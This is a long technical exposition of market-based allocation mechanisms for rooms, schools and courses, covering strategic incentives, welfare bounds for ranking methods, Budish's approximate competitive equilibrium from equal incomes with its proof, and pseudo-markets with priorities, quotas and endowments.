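The square root comes from the liar's uncertainty about everyone else. Suppose each of 100 people has an even chance of making a particular report. The number who make it typically varies by about five either way, so one more is hard to distinguish from chance. It shifts about 8% of the probability from some counts to others, or 0.8% with 10,000 people. A liar therefore faces almost the same distribution of possible markets as an honest person, and in each market envy-freeness rules out a gain. The argument doesn't require prices to respond smoothly to reports, so it holds even if the computed equilibrium sometimes jumps.

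The theorem gives no useful guarantee for three people, because the constant can be large. It also gives none against somebody who knows what the others have reported, and even a large market may offer no protection against such a person. Take 3,000 people, 2,000 of whom value B at 0.2 and 1,000 at 0.8, with 1,000 places each in A, B and C. Prices of 2, 1 and 0 clear this market too. If one of the 1,000 reports 0.4 instead, the other 999 cannot fill the last place in B at any price, because nobody can hold a total probability above one. The price of B has to fall to 0.5, as before, for the 2,000 to want some of it. The liar gains 0.05, as in the market with three people, and would gain the same with three million.

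But someone who doesn't know the other reports loses on average by telling the same lie. Suppose each of the other 2,999 people has an independent one-third chance of valuing B at 0.8, and the computer picks the equilibrium with the higher price for B whenever it exists. The lie works only when the numbers balance exactly, which happens about 1.5% of the time. About half the time, more than 1,000 people value B at 0.8, and the liar ends up with about half of A, worth 0.5, instead of nearly all of B, worth almost 0.8. The rest of the time, the lie makes no difference.

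He, Miralles and colleagues (2018), in *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities*, proved Hylland and Zeckhauser's conjecture without assuming equal budgets or a fixed list of utility functions. Their result covers economies that are regular, a standard condition under which equilibrium prices are well behaved when reports change slightly. The market of 3,000 is at the kind of tipping point this condition excludes.

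*Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, 2026) uses a different mechanism, which offers some protection against people who lie with knowledge of others' reports. The institution first describes the large market it expects and picks an efficient, envy-free target assignment for it. When the reports arrive, it chooses an assignment that is efficient for those reports and as close as possible to the target. Honesty is close to optimal even for someone who knows every other report, as long as the reports together resemble the expected market. The institution must therefore know roughly what people will want before it asks them, which seems more realistic for a college that assigns the same rooms every year than for one assigning rooms for the first time.

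Jackson and Kremer (2003), in *Envy-Freeness and Implementation in Large Economies*, showed that to work robustly when people report in their own interest, a method must be approximately envy-free in large economies.

A designer can also insist on exact truthfulness and accept approximate efficiency and fairness. Hashimoto (2013), in *The Generalized Random Priority Mechanism with Budgets*, built a mechanism that gives nobody a reason to lie in a market of any size, and whose outcomes can approach efficient and envy-free ones as the market grows. This is consistent with Zhou's theorem because the mechanism need not be fully efficient at any finite size.

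### What rankings lose

An institution that doesn't trust reported utilities can ask only for rankings. Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, measured the resulting loss by comparing total utility under random serial dictatorship with the highest possible total. They rescaled each person's values to run from 0 to 1 because different people's utilities have no common unit. With n people, random serial dictatorship achieves, in the worst case, a fraction of the maximum of order 1/√n, and no method based on rankings does better than that order. They found the same result when they rescaled each person's values to add up to 1.

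A simplified version of their example has 100 people who all rank 100 objects in the same order. Ten of them value each of the top ten objects at about 1 and the rest at about 0. The other ninety value the top object at about 1 and the rest at about 0. Giving the top ten objects to the ten people who value them all produces a total utility of about 10. The rankings don't distinguish the two groups, so a ranking method that treats everyone alike gives each person a 1% chance of each object. The ten then have a total utility of about 1 and the ninety a total of about 0.9, for a combined total of less than a fifth of the maximum. With 10,000 people and 10,000 objects, and 100 people who value all of the top 100 objects, the fraction is about 2%.

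More surprisingly, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that strategy-proof methods using full numerical reports also achieve no more than order 1/√n of the highest possible total utility in the worst case. They considered a large crowd that wants one object most, and a few people who each have a different favourite. Total utility is highest if these few get their favourites. But the crowd also places some value on those objects, so if reporting an unusual favourite reliably won it, people in the crowd would falsely report one. A truthful method therefore can't favour unusual reports by much.

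Probabilistic serial also has a worst case of order 1/√n on total utility, as Zhang showed in 2022. It does much better when measured by the largest factor by which another assignment could raise everyone's utility at once. Garg and colleagues proved in 2025 that this factor is never more than ln n + 1, which is about 5.6 for 100 people and 7.9 for 1,000. Immorlica, Lucier, Weyl and Mollner had found examples in 2017 where the factor grows in proportion to ln n, so the new bound is tight up to a constant. Garg and colleagues also proved that the highest possible Nash welfare, the geometric mean of people's utilities, is at most ln n + 1 times what probabilistic serial achieves.

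The two measures differ because total utility can rise while many people lose. In the example with 100 people, the assignment with the highest total leaves 90 with nothing they want, so it doesn't count as an improvement for everyone. The logarithmic bound is probably more relevant for a university that must justify its method to all its students. A factor of five or six is still a large loss, but like the other bounds, it describes the worst case.

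Larger markets remove only some of the waste in ranking methods. *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives*, by Liu and Pycia, shows that random serial dictatorship and similar methods become ordinally efficient in the limit as markets grow, so the mutually beneficial swaps in Che and Kojima's four-person example become unimportant. He and colleagues credit Liu and Pycia (2012) and Pycia (2014) with showing that sensible ranking methods all give nearly the same outcome in large markets, while methods that use numerical reports keep their advantage. They add that school choice data from Boston and New York City fit both findings.

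Hylland and Zeckhauser's three-person example shows why the advantage can persist in larger markets. If each person and each object is copied a thousand times, everyone still submits the same ranking, so a symmetric ranking method still fails to produce the assignment they would all prefer.

### Where numbers add little

These examples depend on many people wanting the same things. He et al. cite two 2014 papers, one by Lee and Yariv and one by Che and Tercieux, which found that some ranking methods can be efficient when people's utilities are drawn from independent distributions.

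Suppose each of 1,000 people values each of 1,000 objects at an independent random number between 0 and 1, and they choose in random order. Someone choosing from k remaining objects gets the best of k random numbers, which averages k/(k + 1). The average over all 1,000 people is more than 0.99. No method could average more than 1, so asking people for numerical values instead of rankings would raise the average by less than 1%. With ten people and ten objects the average is about 0.8, which leaves more room for improvement. Dormitory rooms are probably somewhere between independent values and complete agreement, since most students want a large, quiet room but differ on which friends they want to live near.

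Asking for numerical values also helps less when people report them inaccurately. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's example, total utility is 133⅓ under a ranking method, 180 when B goes to the person who values it at 80, and only 110 when B goes to one of the other two. If the reports identify the right person two times in three, the market achieves half the possible gain over the ranking method. If they do no better than chance, it gains nothing. The market could even do worse than a ranking method if errors in the numbers reversed people's true order of preference but the same people would have ranked the objects correctly.

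Even accurate and honest numbers do not show who needs an object most. *Targeting Without Transfers* (Tokarski, 2026) considers a designer who wants to maximise total utility on a common scale of need, for instance in public housing. One applicant might value two flats at 10 and 5, and another might value them at 2 and 1. Both would make the same choice from any menu of lotteries over the flats, so no truthful method can distinguish them. A truthful method can elicit only how much each person values one flat relative to the other.

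Relative values can still indicate need, because people with greater need may be pickier or less picky than others. In a model of large markets with scarce goods, Tokarski found that an equal-budget market often maximises total utility when people with greater need are pickier. When they are less picky, the designer can sometimes do better by offering a larger total amount to anyone who accepts a mixture of goods. In a housing lottery, that could mean a better chance of getting some flat for people who agree to take whichever one comes up. Tokarski cites evidence that lower-income applicants for affordable housing are less selective. The mixture causes some inefficiency, because people who accept it would like to swap with one another afterwards, but it directs more of the supply to those in greater need.

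### Truthful methods that use numbers

Some methods use numerical reports without giving anyone a reason to lie. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues describe one for assigning three objects to three people. The people are put in a random order, and the first reports a number α between 0 and 1, the value of their second choice when their first is worth 1 and their last is worth 0. That person gets their first choice with probability (6 − 2α³)/8, their second with probability (1 + 3α²)/8, and their last with the remaining probability. The next person picks from the two objects left, and the third gets the other.

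A person who reports α = 0 gets a 3/4 chance of their favourite and a 1/8 chance of each of the others. One who reports α = 1 gets an even chance of their top two. Raising α lowers the chance of both the worst outcome and the best. If the second choice is worth v to them, their expected utility is (6 − 2α³ + v + 3vα²)/8, which is highest at α = v, so reporting truthfully is optimal. In the worst case this method achieves 69.9% of the maximum total utility, compared with 66.7% for the best ranking method. The improvement is small, partly because the first person sometimes gets their last choice even though everything was available.

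In *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching*, Abebe, Cole and colleagues (2019) found a method for any number of people. They compared each person's utility with what that person would get in the Nash bargaining solution, the assignment that maximises the product of everyone's gains over an equal chance of every object. With n people, a ranking method may give somebody as little as 1/(n − 1) of this benchmark. In their example, n − 1 people rank the same object first, and each has a different second choice. One of them cares almost only about the top object, while the others like their second choices nearly as much. The Nash bargaining solution gives that person the top object, at little loss to anyone else. The rankings don't show who that person is, so a ranking method may give them only a 1/(n − 1) chance of it.

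Their mechanism builds on a 2013 method by Cole and others, which finds the assignment that maximises the product of people's utilities, then gives each person only a fraction of their share. The fraction is the product of everyone else's utilities, divided by what that product would be if the person were absent. A person's final utility is therefore the product of everyone's utilities, including their own, divided by a number that their report cannot affect. Each person does best by reporting truthfully, because the method then maximises that product. Everyone keeps at least 1/e, or about 37%, of their share, but withholding the rest may leave people with no object at all, which is unacceptable when the objects are homes.

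Abebe and colleagues solved this by dealing with only half of the people at a time:

1. Draw half of the people at random.
2. Run the 2013 method for them on all the objects, measuring their utilities as gains over an equal chance of every object.
3. Give each of them half of the resulting share, and bring their total probability up to one with an equal lottery over the objects.
4. Repeat the process with the remaining people and whatever is left of the objects.

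Halving the shares in step 3 leaves enough of every object for the equal lottery. Reporting truthfully remains optimal because a person's report has no effect until the draw selects them, after which the 2013 method applies to them.

The mechanism guarantees each person at least 1/(4eρ) of their benchmark utility. One factor of 2 comes from the chance of missing the first draw, another from halving the shares, and e from the fraction that the 2013 method withholds. ρ measures how much a person's utility in the Nash bargaining solution can fall when other people leave. Surprisingly, it can fall because a departure can weaken a remaining person's claim to their favorite item. Suppose one person likes B best and C second, and another likes B best and A second. A third person who wants only C can block the first from falling back on C, which strengthens the first person's claim to B. If the third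 person leaves, the first may have to share B.

Abebe and colleagues proved that ρ grows no faster than 2^(2√(log n)), which is slower than any power of n, so in very large markets their guarantee beats any ranking method's. At ordinary sizes, the proved bound improves little on rankings. If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore an unspecified constant, ρ could be about 80 for 1,000 people. The guarantee would then be only about 1/870 of the benchmark, compared with 1/999 for rankings. However, in all of the many cases they tried by computer, ρ was at most 1, which would make the guarantee about 1/11 at any size.

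## Approximate equilibrium for bundles: Budish's existence theorem

All the methods so far give each person one object. A student usually needs four or five courses a term, and the value of a course often depends on the rest of the schedule. Two courses can be complements, if one helps with the other, or substitutes, if they cover similar material.

Probability shares can't express such preferences. Suppose a student wants courses X and Y only as a pair and holds a 1/2 chance of each. The draw might give the student both courses half the time and neither otherwise, or exactly one of them every time. The student values the first at half the value of the pair and the second at nothing, but the probability shares are the same in both cases. Some combinations of lotteries over bundles also can't be implemented by any joint draw, as Miralles and Pycia's example with pairs showed.

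Even when values simply add up, a lottery can end very unequally. Two people share a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock, which they value as follows:

| | Big diamond | Small diamond | Pretty rock | Ugly rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 70 | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 52 | 40 | 5 | 3 |

If each person has one token to spend on probability shares, prices of 1.04, 0.80, 0.10 and 0.06 clear the market. Person 1 buys a 96% chance of the big diamond and nothing else. Person 2 buys the other three objects and the remaining 4% chance. So 4% of the time, person 2 gets everything and person 1 gets nothing. Likewise, a student could spend a whole budget on a chance at a star professor's class and not get in.

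The example comes from Eric Budish's *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (2011). Budish kept the token money but sold whole courses instead of chances of getting them. Everyone gets a definite schedule, and chance enters mainly through small random differences in budgets.

### Two diamonds and two rocks

Now suppose each person may take at most two objects. Both people rank the bundles in the same order, starting with the two diamonds, then the big diamond with the pretty rock, then the big diamond with the ugly rock. Under random serial dictatorship, whoever goes first takes both diamonds and leaves the rocks.

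This is hard to avoid by choosing another truthful method. Budish (2008), an earlier draft of *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, cites results by Pápai, Ehlers and Klaus, and Hatfield showing that, under mild extra conditions, the only strategy-proof and ex post efficient methods for assigning bundles are dictatorships. In a dictatorship, one of any two people makes all their choices before the other makes any.

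Equal budgets fail here, as they did when two people wanted the same house. At any prices, both people buy the same bundle, so each object has either two buyers or none.

A 1% difference between the budgets fixes this. If one person has 1 token and the other has 1.01, the market clears at prices of 1.01 for the big diamond, 0.90 for the small diamond, 0.10 for the pretty rock and 0 for the ugly rock. The poorer person can't afford the big diamond and buys the small diamond and the pretty rock for exactly 1 token. The richer person spends the whole budget on the big diamond and takes the free ugly rock. If the institution assigns the budgets at random, each person has an even chance of getting the better bundle.

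The difference in budgets has to be small. With budgets of 1 and 3, prices of 1.9 and 1.1 for the diamonds would let the richer person buy both and the poorer person neither. Budish (2010), in seminar slides on *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, points out that serial dictatorship is an exact equilibrium with very unequal budgets, such as 1, k + 1, (k + 1)² and so on if students take at most k courses. He adds that the prices must apply to single objects. If the institution could price the pair of diamonds separately, it could charge 1.01 for the pair and more than 1 for either diamond alone, and the richer person would again get both.

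### The definition

Suppose there are M courses, with qⱼ seats in course j. A schedule contains at most k courses and at most one seat in each. A student's permissible schedules have no clashing courses and no courses whose prerequisites the student lacks. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if student i gets course j and 0 otherwise. Students can rank their permissible schedules in any order, so courses can be substitutes or complements. The mechanism uses only these rankings, although in practice students may find it easier to report numbers from which a computer can calculate the rankings.

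An (α, β)-approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, or A-CEEI, is a list of prices pⱼ ≥ 0, a budget bᵢ for each student and a schedule for each student that meet three conditions:

1. Each student gets their favourite permissible schedule among those they can afford, meaning those with Σⱼ pⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ bᵢ.
2. Every budget lies between 1 and 1 + β.
3. The clearing error, √(Σⱼ zⱼ²), is at most α.

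For a course with a positive price, zⱼ is the number of students who get the course minus the number of seats. For a course with a price of zero, zⱼ counts only students in excess of the seats. Empty seats don't count in that case because any student who wanted one could have taken it, so none are wasted.

The clearing error is a Euclidean distance, so if one course has three students too many, another has four too few and the rest balance, the error is √(9 + 16) = 5. In the diamonds example with equal budgets of 1, if the big diamond costs 2 and the other prices stay the same, both people buy the small diamond and the pretty rock. Those two objects each have one buyer too many and the big diamond has one too few. The unsold ugly rock adds nothing because it is free, so the error is √3. With α = β = 0, the definition describes an exact equilibrium from equal incomes.

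### The theorem

Budish proved that for any β > 0, however small, there is an A-CEEI with a clearing error of at most

α = √(σM)/2, where σ is the smaller of 2k and M.

The number σ limits how much one student's demand can jump when prices change slightly. At worst, the student drops k courses and picks up k different ones, which changes 2k entries in their schedule by one each. When 2k is no more than M, as it usually is, the bound equals √(kM/2), the form in Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein's *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* (2018).

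The institution can also choose the budgets, drawing them at random or ordering them by seniority or grades. An equilibrium exists with budgets arbitrarily close to those chosen.

In one semester at Harvard Business School, students took five courses each from a list of 50. With k = 5 and M = 50, σ is 10 and the bound is √500/2, or about 11.2. An error of that size could be 11 seats in one course, or 3 seats in each of 13 courses, out of about 4,500 seats. Because the bound is on Euclidean distance, the total number of misplaced seats can be larger when the error is spread over many courses. The worst case is 75 seats, with 25 courses off by two and 25 off by one, which is less than 2% of all seats.

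The bound would be the same with ten times as many students and seats, so the error shrinks as a share of the seats as the school grows. If budgets are exactly equal, however, the error can grow with the number of students. If 1,000 students have the same budget and identical preferences, every course has either 1,000 takers or none.

### How the proof works

The proof starts with a rule that raises the prices of overfull courses and lowers the prices of underfilled ones. If z(p) is the list of each course's demand minus its supply at prices p, the rule is f(p) = p + z(p), with some adjustments to keep prices within a fixed range. Prices that the rule leaves unchanged clear the market. But such prices may not exist, because students demand whole courses, so a small price change can make demand jump. For example, a student with a budget of 1,000 drops a schedule when its price rises from 999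 to 1,001.

Giving students slightly different budgets spreads out the jumps in demand. If all the students had a budget of 1,000, they could all drop the same schedule at once when its price rose above 1,000. With budgets of 1,000, 1,002, 1,004 and so on, they drop it one at a time as the price rises.

For each student and schedule, the prices at which the schedule costs exactly the student's budget form a flat surface in a space with one dimension for each of the M courses. With two courses, these surfaces are lines. Two lines usually cross at a point, but a third passes through the same point only by coincidence, and a slight shift moves it off the point. In the same way, tiny adjustments to what each student can spend on each schedule ensure that no more than M surfaces meet at any point. At any given prices, then, at most M students are on the verge of being unable to afford a schedule,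 even if the school has thousands of students.

To smooth demand, the proof replaces the value of f at each point with the set of all weighted averages of the values f takes arbitrarily close by. Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point, p\*, of this smoothed rule. Some weighted average of the demands at prices close to p\* therefore clears the market exactly.

If p\* lies on none of the surfaces, demand doesn't change nearby, and p\* clears the market with no error. Otherwise, at most M students are on the edge of affording a schedule. In the simplest case, each of them is on the edge for one schedule, and at nearby prices they buy either that schedule or a fallback. Everyone else's choice stays the same. The average that clears the market is then equivalent to giving each student on the edge a fraction a of that schedule and 1 − a of the fallback, where a can differ between students.

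**Rounding back to whole schedules.** Suppose a separate weighted coin toss gives each of these students the first schedule with probability a and the second with probability 1 − a. Demand still equals supply on average. If a student's two schedules differ in d courses, that student's toss adds a(1 − a)d to the expected squared error, and these contributions add up because the tosses are independent. Since a(1 − a) is at most 1/4, d is at most σ, and there are at most M tosses, the expected squared error is at most σM/4. At least one combination of results has a squared error no greater than the average, so its error is at most √(σM)/2.

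Without tossing these coins, the mechanism can keep the prices p\* and very slightly adjust the budgets of the students on the edge, so that each can or can't afford the schedule in question, as the good combination requires. The same bound holds when one student is on the edge for several schedules, though the calculation is longer.

Budish gives an example in which rounding produces a market-clearing error as large as the theorem allows. Courses A, B, C and D have two seats each and cost 402, 401, 400 and 399. Each of four students most wants a set of three courses and, failing that, the remaining course alone.

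| | Budget | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 1,203 | A, B, C | D |
| Student 2 | 1,202 | A, B, D | C |
| Student 3 | 1,201 | A, C, D | B |
| Student 4 | 1,200 | B, C, D | A |

Each first choice costs exactly the student's budget, so all four students can only just afford theirs. If each student got half of their first choice and half of their second, every course would have exactly two takers. But with whole schedules, every combination has an error of 2. If all four get their first choices, each course has three takers. If only student 1 gets the second choice, A, B and C balance but D has four takers. The theorem's bound is also 2, because k = 3 and M = 4 give σ = 4. Budish used larger versions of this example to show that no smaller bound holds for all markets, but he considered such preferences unrealistic and hoped that errors would be smaller in real markets.

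The proof doesn't provide a practical way to find p\*, and Othman and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium within the bound is computationally hard in general.

### Fairness with indivisible courses

Since nobody can guarantee an envy-free division of a single diamond, Budish proposed two weaker tests. A student's maximin share is the best they could guarantee themselves if they divided all the seats into N schedules, one for each of the N students, and then received the one they liked least. In the diamonds example, the best division for either person puts the big diamond with the ugly rock and the small diamond with the pretty rock. The second bundle is the maximin share, worth 28 to person 1 and 45 to person 2. Serial dictatorship fails this test because it leaves one person with only the rocks, worth 5 or 8.

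Harvard's lecture notes *Indivisible Goods* (2026) prove that with three or more people, it is sometimes impossible to give everyone their maximin share, even if the value of a bundle is just the sum of the values of its items. A-CEEI offers a slightly lower guarantee, in which the student divides the seats into N + 1 schedules instead of N.

The guarantee follows from the near-equal budgets. At the prices in the proof, the total cost of all the seats exceeds the students' combined budgets by at most an arbitrarily small amount. If β is below 1/N, the budgets total less than N + 1 tokens. So if a student divides the seats into N + 1 schedules, at least one costs less than 1 token, and even the poorest student can afford it. The student's actual schedule must be at least as good as that one, and so at least as good as the worst of the N + 1.

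With 500 students, this requires budgets within 0.2% of each other, for example between 1,000 and just under 1,002 tokens. The bound on the clearing error is the same for every positive β, so such a narrow range doesn't weaken it.

The extra schedule can weaken the guarantee in a small group. If two people share two diamonds and nothing else, one of the three bundles must be empty, so the guarantee is worthless. Budish proved a somewhat stronger guarantee for markets that clear exactly, under which each person in the diamonds-and-rocks example gets a diamond.

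His other test limits envy to a single good. If one student envies another's schedule, it must be possible to eliminate the envy by removing one course from that schedule. The person with the small diamond may envy the person with the big one, but wouldn't trade for the ugly rock that remains once the big diamond is removed.

A-CEEI passes this test if β is below 1/(k − 1). Suppose Ann envies Bob, who has k courses, and removing any one of them would not end her envy. Then she can't afford any of the k schedules formed by removing one of Bob's courses, so the total cost of these schedules is more than k times her budget. Each of Bob's courses appears in k − 1 of the schedules, so their total cost is also k − 1 times what Bob paid, which is at most k − 1 times his budget. Bob's budget must therefore be more than k/(k − 1) times Ann's, which the limit on β rules out. The same argument works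 if Bob has fewer courses. With five courses, budgets may differ by almost 25%, so when there are more than a handful of students, budgets must be nearly equal because of the maximin guarantee.

Both tests allow large inequalities when one object matters far more than the rest. Person 1 values the bundle with the big diamond at 72 and the other at 28, yet the allocation passes both tests whichever bundle person 1 gets. If each person takes only one object, every allocation passes the envy test, because removing that object leaves nothing to envy. The tests are more useful for schedules of several courses, where they prevent one student from getting all the popular courses while another with the same tastes gets none.

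### Efficiency and truthfulness

An A-CEEI is efficient only for the seats that students receive. The same cost argument as in the earlier markets shows that students can't improve on it by trading those seats.

But somebody may want an empty seat in a course with a positive price. In the example with four courses, the theorem allows an outcome in which all four students get their second choices and half the seats are empty. Student 1 could then switch from D to A, B and C without taking a seat from anyone.

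Efficiency after the budgets are drawn also doesn't imply efficiency before the draw. When each person wants just one object, only the order of the budgets matters, and A-CEEI gives the same result as random serial dictatorship. A person with a budget of 1,000 has priority over someone with a budget of 999, just as they would over someone with a budget of 1. The mechanism therefore misses the improvement that everyone wanted in Hylland and Zeckhauser's three-person example. Like random serial dictatorship, it can also leave one person envying another's lottery before the draw. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, trace both failures to the mechanism's use of different prices for different draws of the budgets.

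Students can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences in a small market. Budish gives an example with one seat in each of four courses, a, b, c and d. Student 1 ranks the pairs {d, a}, {d, b} and {d, c} in that order, and student 2 ranks {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}. With equal budgets there are two exact equilibria. In the first, student 1 gets {d, b} and student 2 gets {a, c}. In the second, student 1 gets {d, c} and student 2 gets {a, b}. The mechanism picks one at random. If student 1 pretends to like {a, b} best, the second equilibrium disappears because student 1 would seem to envy student 2, so student 1 is certain to get {d, b}.

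To do this, student 1 has to know the other student's preferences and be sure of not receiving {a, b}. As in Hylland and Zeckhauser's mechanism, a student in a large market who can't affect prices does best by reporting truthfully. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023) notes that the random budgets leave the mechanism envy-free except for tie-breaking, which makes it strategy-proof in the large. A student can envy only those who drew larger budgets.

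### When the clearing error matters

An error of 11 seats is minor in a lecture course with 200 places, but it could leave a seminar with 12 places with 23 students or just one. The theorem limits the error across all courses together, but all of it could fall on a single small one. Nguyen and colleagues consider separate limits for each course more practical, because a designer can then reduce each course's capacity in advance by the largest possible overrun. Doing this with Budish's bound at Harvard would mean holding back 11 seats in each of 50 courses, or about 12% of all the seats.

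When Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017) adapted A-CEEI for the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in *Course Match*, they found that overfull courses are a bigger problem than empty seats. The school would not accept a solution that exceeded a course's maximum capacity. A course with a target of 36 students has some flexibility if its room has 40 seats. But for 300 courses and students taking up to eight each, the bound on the error is about 35, which would allow 48 courses to be five students over each. A school with strict limits therefore needs a further step to remove the excess, although errors in computer runs on real course data have usually been smaller than the bound.

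The theorem's bound may be too loose to be useful in very small markets. In the diamonds example, k = 2 and M = 4 give a bound of 2, which is also the error from giving nobody anything at positive prices. That example has an exact equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The bound also stops being useful when people want many copies of the same object. Suppose there are 16 kinds of object with 100 copies of each, and one buyer wants either all 1,600 or nothing. That buyer's demand can jump so much that the general form of the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 800, while leaving every object unallocated gives an error of 400. Course allocation avoids this problem because no student needs more than one seat in a course, so each student's demand can change by only a few seats at a time.

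## Priorities, constraints and lotteries over bundles

A-CEEI handles bundles by giving up the lotteries of the Hylland–Zeckhauser market. Other economists have kept the lotteries and adapted the market to institutions' existing rules, such as sibling priority at a school or a minimum number of doctors in rural hospitals.

### Prices that depend on priority

A school might admit siblings first, then children who live nearby, then everyone else. Most systems break ties within a group by lottery number. He and colleagues break them with token money, charging each priority group its own price for the school. The prices follow a cutoff:

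- Children in groups above the cutoff group pay nothing.
- Children in the cutoff group pay a price that clears the remaining seats.
- Children in groups below it face an infinite price, so they have no chance of a seat.

Suppose a school has 100 seats and siblings take 30. If the neighbourhood children would take more than 70 at a price of zero, they are the cutoff group, and a positive price cuts their demand to 70. If they want only 50, the cutoff moves down to everyone else, who compete for the last 20 seats. When all children have the same priority everywhere, the market is the same as Hylland and Zeckhauser's. Yinghua He and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists by applying Kakutani's theorem to prices for each priority group at each school, instead of one price per school.

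The cutoff protects priorities before the draw as well as after it. If a child has any chance of a seat at a school, nobody with higher priority there has any chance of ending up somewhere they like less, because the school was free for them and they could have taken a seat for certain. Children in the same priority group at a school also face the same price there, a condition that He and colleagues call equal claim. With equal budgets, the market's possible outcomes are exactly the assignments that fill every seat and meet both conditions.

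Some of those outcomes are bad for the children. Suppose schools A and B have one seat each. Ann prefers A but has priority at B, and Ben prefers B but has priority at A. In one equilibrium, each gets their favourite. In another, Ben fills A and Ann fills B, so each faces an infinite price at their favourite, even though both would rather swap. The cheapest-lottery rule ensures that every equilibrium is efficient when there are no priorities, but not when there are.

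He and colleagues prove that any assignment that is efficient among those meeting both conditions is an equilibrium, so a computer can search for a better equilibrium. Even the best equilibrium may leave everyone worse off than an assignment that overrides someone's priority. They also prove that every equilibrium is efficient if one treats priorities as the schools' own preferences. This is reasonable for a school that ranks applicants by test scores, but harder to defend when the priority exists only for the family's convenience.

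### Quotas and exact draws

A school district may also want between 10 and 40 low-income children at one school. Such a quota sets a minimum and maximum for the sum of a block of cells in the table of probabilities. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem covers only row and column totals, so a table can satisfy other quotas on average without being a mixture of assignments that all satisfy them.

Echenique, Miralles and Zhang (2020), in *Constrained Pseudo-Market Equilibrium*, describe a 2013 result by Budish, Che, Kojima and Milgrom on when an institution can carry out every table that satisfies its quotas. A collection of blocks is a hierarchy if, for any two of them, either they share no cells or one contains the other. It is a bihierarchy if it can be split into two hierarchies. When the quotas include the usual ones on cells, rows and columns, the institution can carry out every such table,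 whatever whole numbers the quotas use, if and only if the blocks form a bihierarchy.

In an ordinary assignment problem, the row constraints form one hierarchy and the column constraints form the other. A quota for low-income children at one school covers part of a column, and a cap on all the hospitals in a region covers several whole columns. Both kinds of constraint fit into the second hierarchy as long as no two constraints in it partly overlap.

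When quotas overlap, a set of admission chances can satisfy every quota on average even though no lottery can deliver it. Suppose a school may take at most one child from any street, at most one from any nursery and at most one from any sports club. Ann and Ben live on the same street, Ben and Cat attend the same nursery, and Ann and Cat belong to the same club. Giving each child a 1/2 chance satisfies every quota on average, because each pair's chances add up to one. But the school can never admit more than one of the three, so their chances cannot add up to more than one, and here they add up to 1½.

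Course allocation easily produces such overlaps. Echenique and colleagues, in *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, describe a school where students may take one course per time slot and one per subject. A finance course on Monday morning belongs to a block for its time slot, a block for its subject and the column for its seats. All three overlap, and none contains another, so they cannot form a bihierarchy.

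Budish, Che, Kojima and Milgrom also built a market in probability shares for people who want several objects. This market clears exactly, but Mollner and Weyl (2018), in *Lottery Equilibrium*, list it as requiring additive values, which rules out courses that are worth more together than separately.

### Putting a price on each constraint

Echenique, Miralles and Zhang start with the final assignments that an institution allows, whatever its rules, and consider only weighted averages of those assignments. The institution can carry out each resulting table by drawing one of the allowed assignments, with the weights as probabilities, so they don't have to determine which tables it can carry out.

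The upper boundary of this set consists of flat faces, each of which corresponds to an inequality of the form Σ aᵢⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ b with no negative coefficients. Inequalities that involve one person simply limit what that person may buy. Every other inequality c gets a price p_c, and person i pays, for the whole of object j,

pᵢⱼ = Σ_c aᵢⱼ(c) p_c,

where aᵢⱼ(c) is the coefficient in inequality c. An inequality with room to spare has a price of zero. The price of a dormitory room in the Hylland–Zeckhauser market is the price of the constraint that only one person can have it.

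A minimum for one group of posts can be restated as a maximum for the rest. If 100 doctors must all have a post and at least 20 must work in rural hospitals, then at most 80 can work in urban ones. The price of that limit is added to the price of every urban post, which leads some doctors to choose rural ones.

The method even works for roommates. Suppose student 1 likes student 3 best, student 3 likes student 2 best, and student 2 likes student 1 best, and all three would rather share than live alone. No pairing is stable, because whichever two share a room, one of them would rather share with the third student, who would agree. But if each student pays 2 tokens for their favourite, 1 for the other student and nothing to live alone, then one token buys a 1/3 chance of each outcome. For suitable utilities this is an equilibrium, and the institution can deliver it by choosing one of the three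 possible pairs with equal probability.

Echenique, Miralles and Zhang proved that an equilibrium exists whenever people prefer any object to nothing, and that at least one equilibrium is efficient among the allowed assignments. Nobody envies anyone whom the constraints treat the same way, but two people whom the constraints treat differently may face different prices, and one may envy the other.

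The practical obstacle is the number of constraints. Their description of a school district with separate quotas for two groups of pupils has one inequality per group for every possible set of schools. With 20 schools, each group has more than a million inequalities, although many may be redundant. They offer no easy description for bundles of courses.

### When people already own something

A new assignment can leave students who already live in a dormitory, or teachers who apply to move between schools, worse off. Setting each person's budget equal to the market value of what they own is a natural way to protect them, but there may then be no prices that clear the market, as Hylland and Zeckhauser showed in an example with one place in A and two in B.

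The underlying problem is that some people don't spend all their tokens. When budgets come only from what people own, they add up to the value of all the objects, so everything sells only if people spend every token. But when A costs more than B, the person who prefers B has tokens left over after buying all of B, and no use for them.

Echenique, Miralles and Zhang solve this by giving person i a budget of

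α + (1 − α) × (the value of what person i owns),

where α is a number the institution chooses. They proved that an equilibrium exists for every α above zero, however small. In the example, B is free, A costs 6α/(1 + 2α), and everyone's budget is half the price of A. The two people who prefer A each buy half of it, and the third person takes B. With α = 0.1, A costs 0.5 tokens and each budget is 0.25, of which 0.1 is the fixed part and 0.15 comes from ownership.

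The fixed part still matters when α is small, because prices in the example fall along with α and the fixed part always makes up at least a third of each budget.

Echenique, Miralles and Zhang (2023), in *Balanced equilibrium in pseudo-markets with endowments*, propose using such a market for school choice. They argue that priorities are a weak kind of right, because a child with high priority at a school may still not get in, while a child who owns a seat can use it. Everyone in their market does at least as well as they would with a mixture of their own holdings, weighted 1 − α, and the average holdings, weighted α. If one child envies another, the envied child's original holdings must be worth more at market prices.

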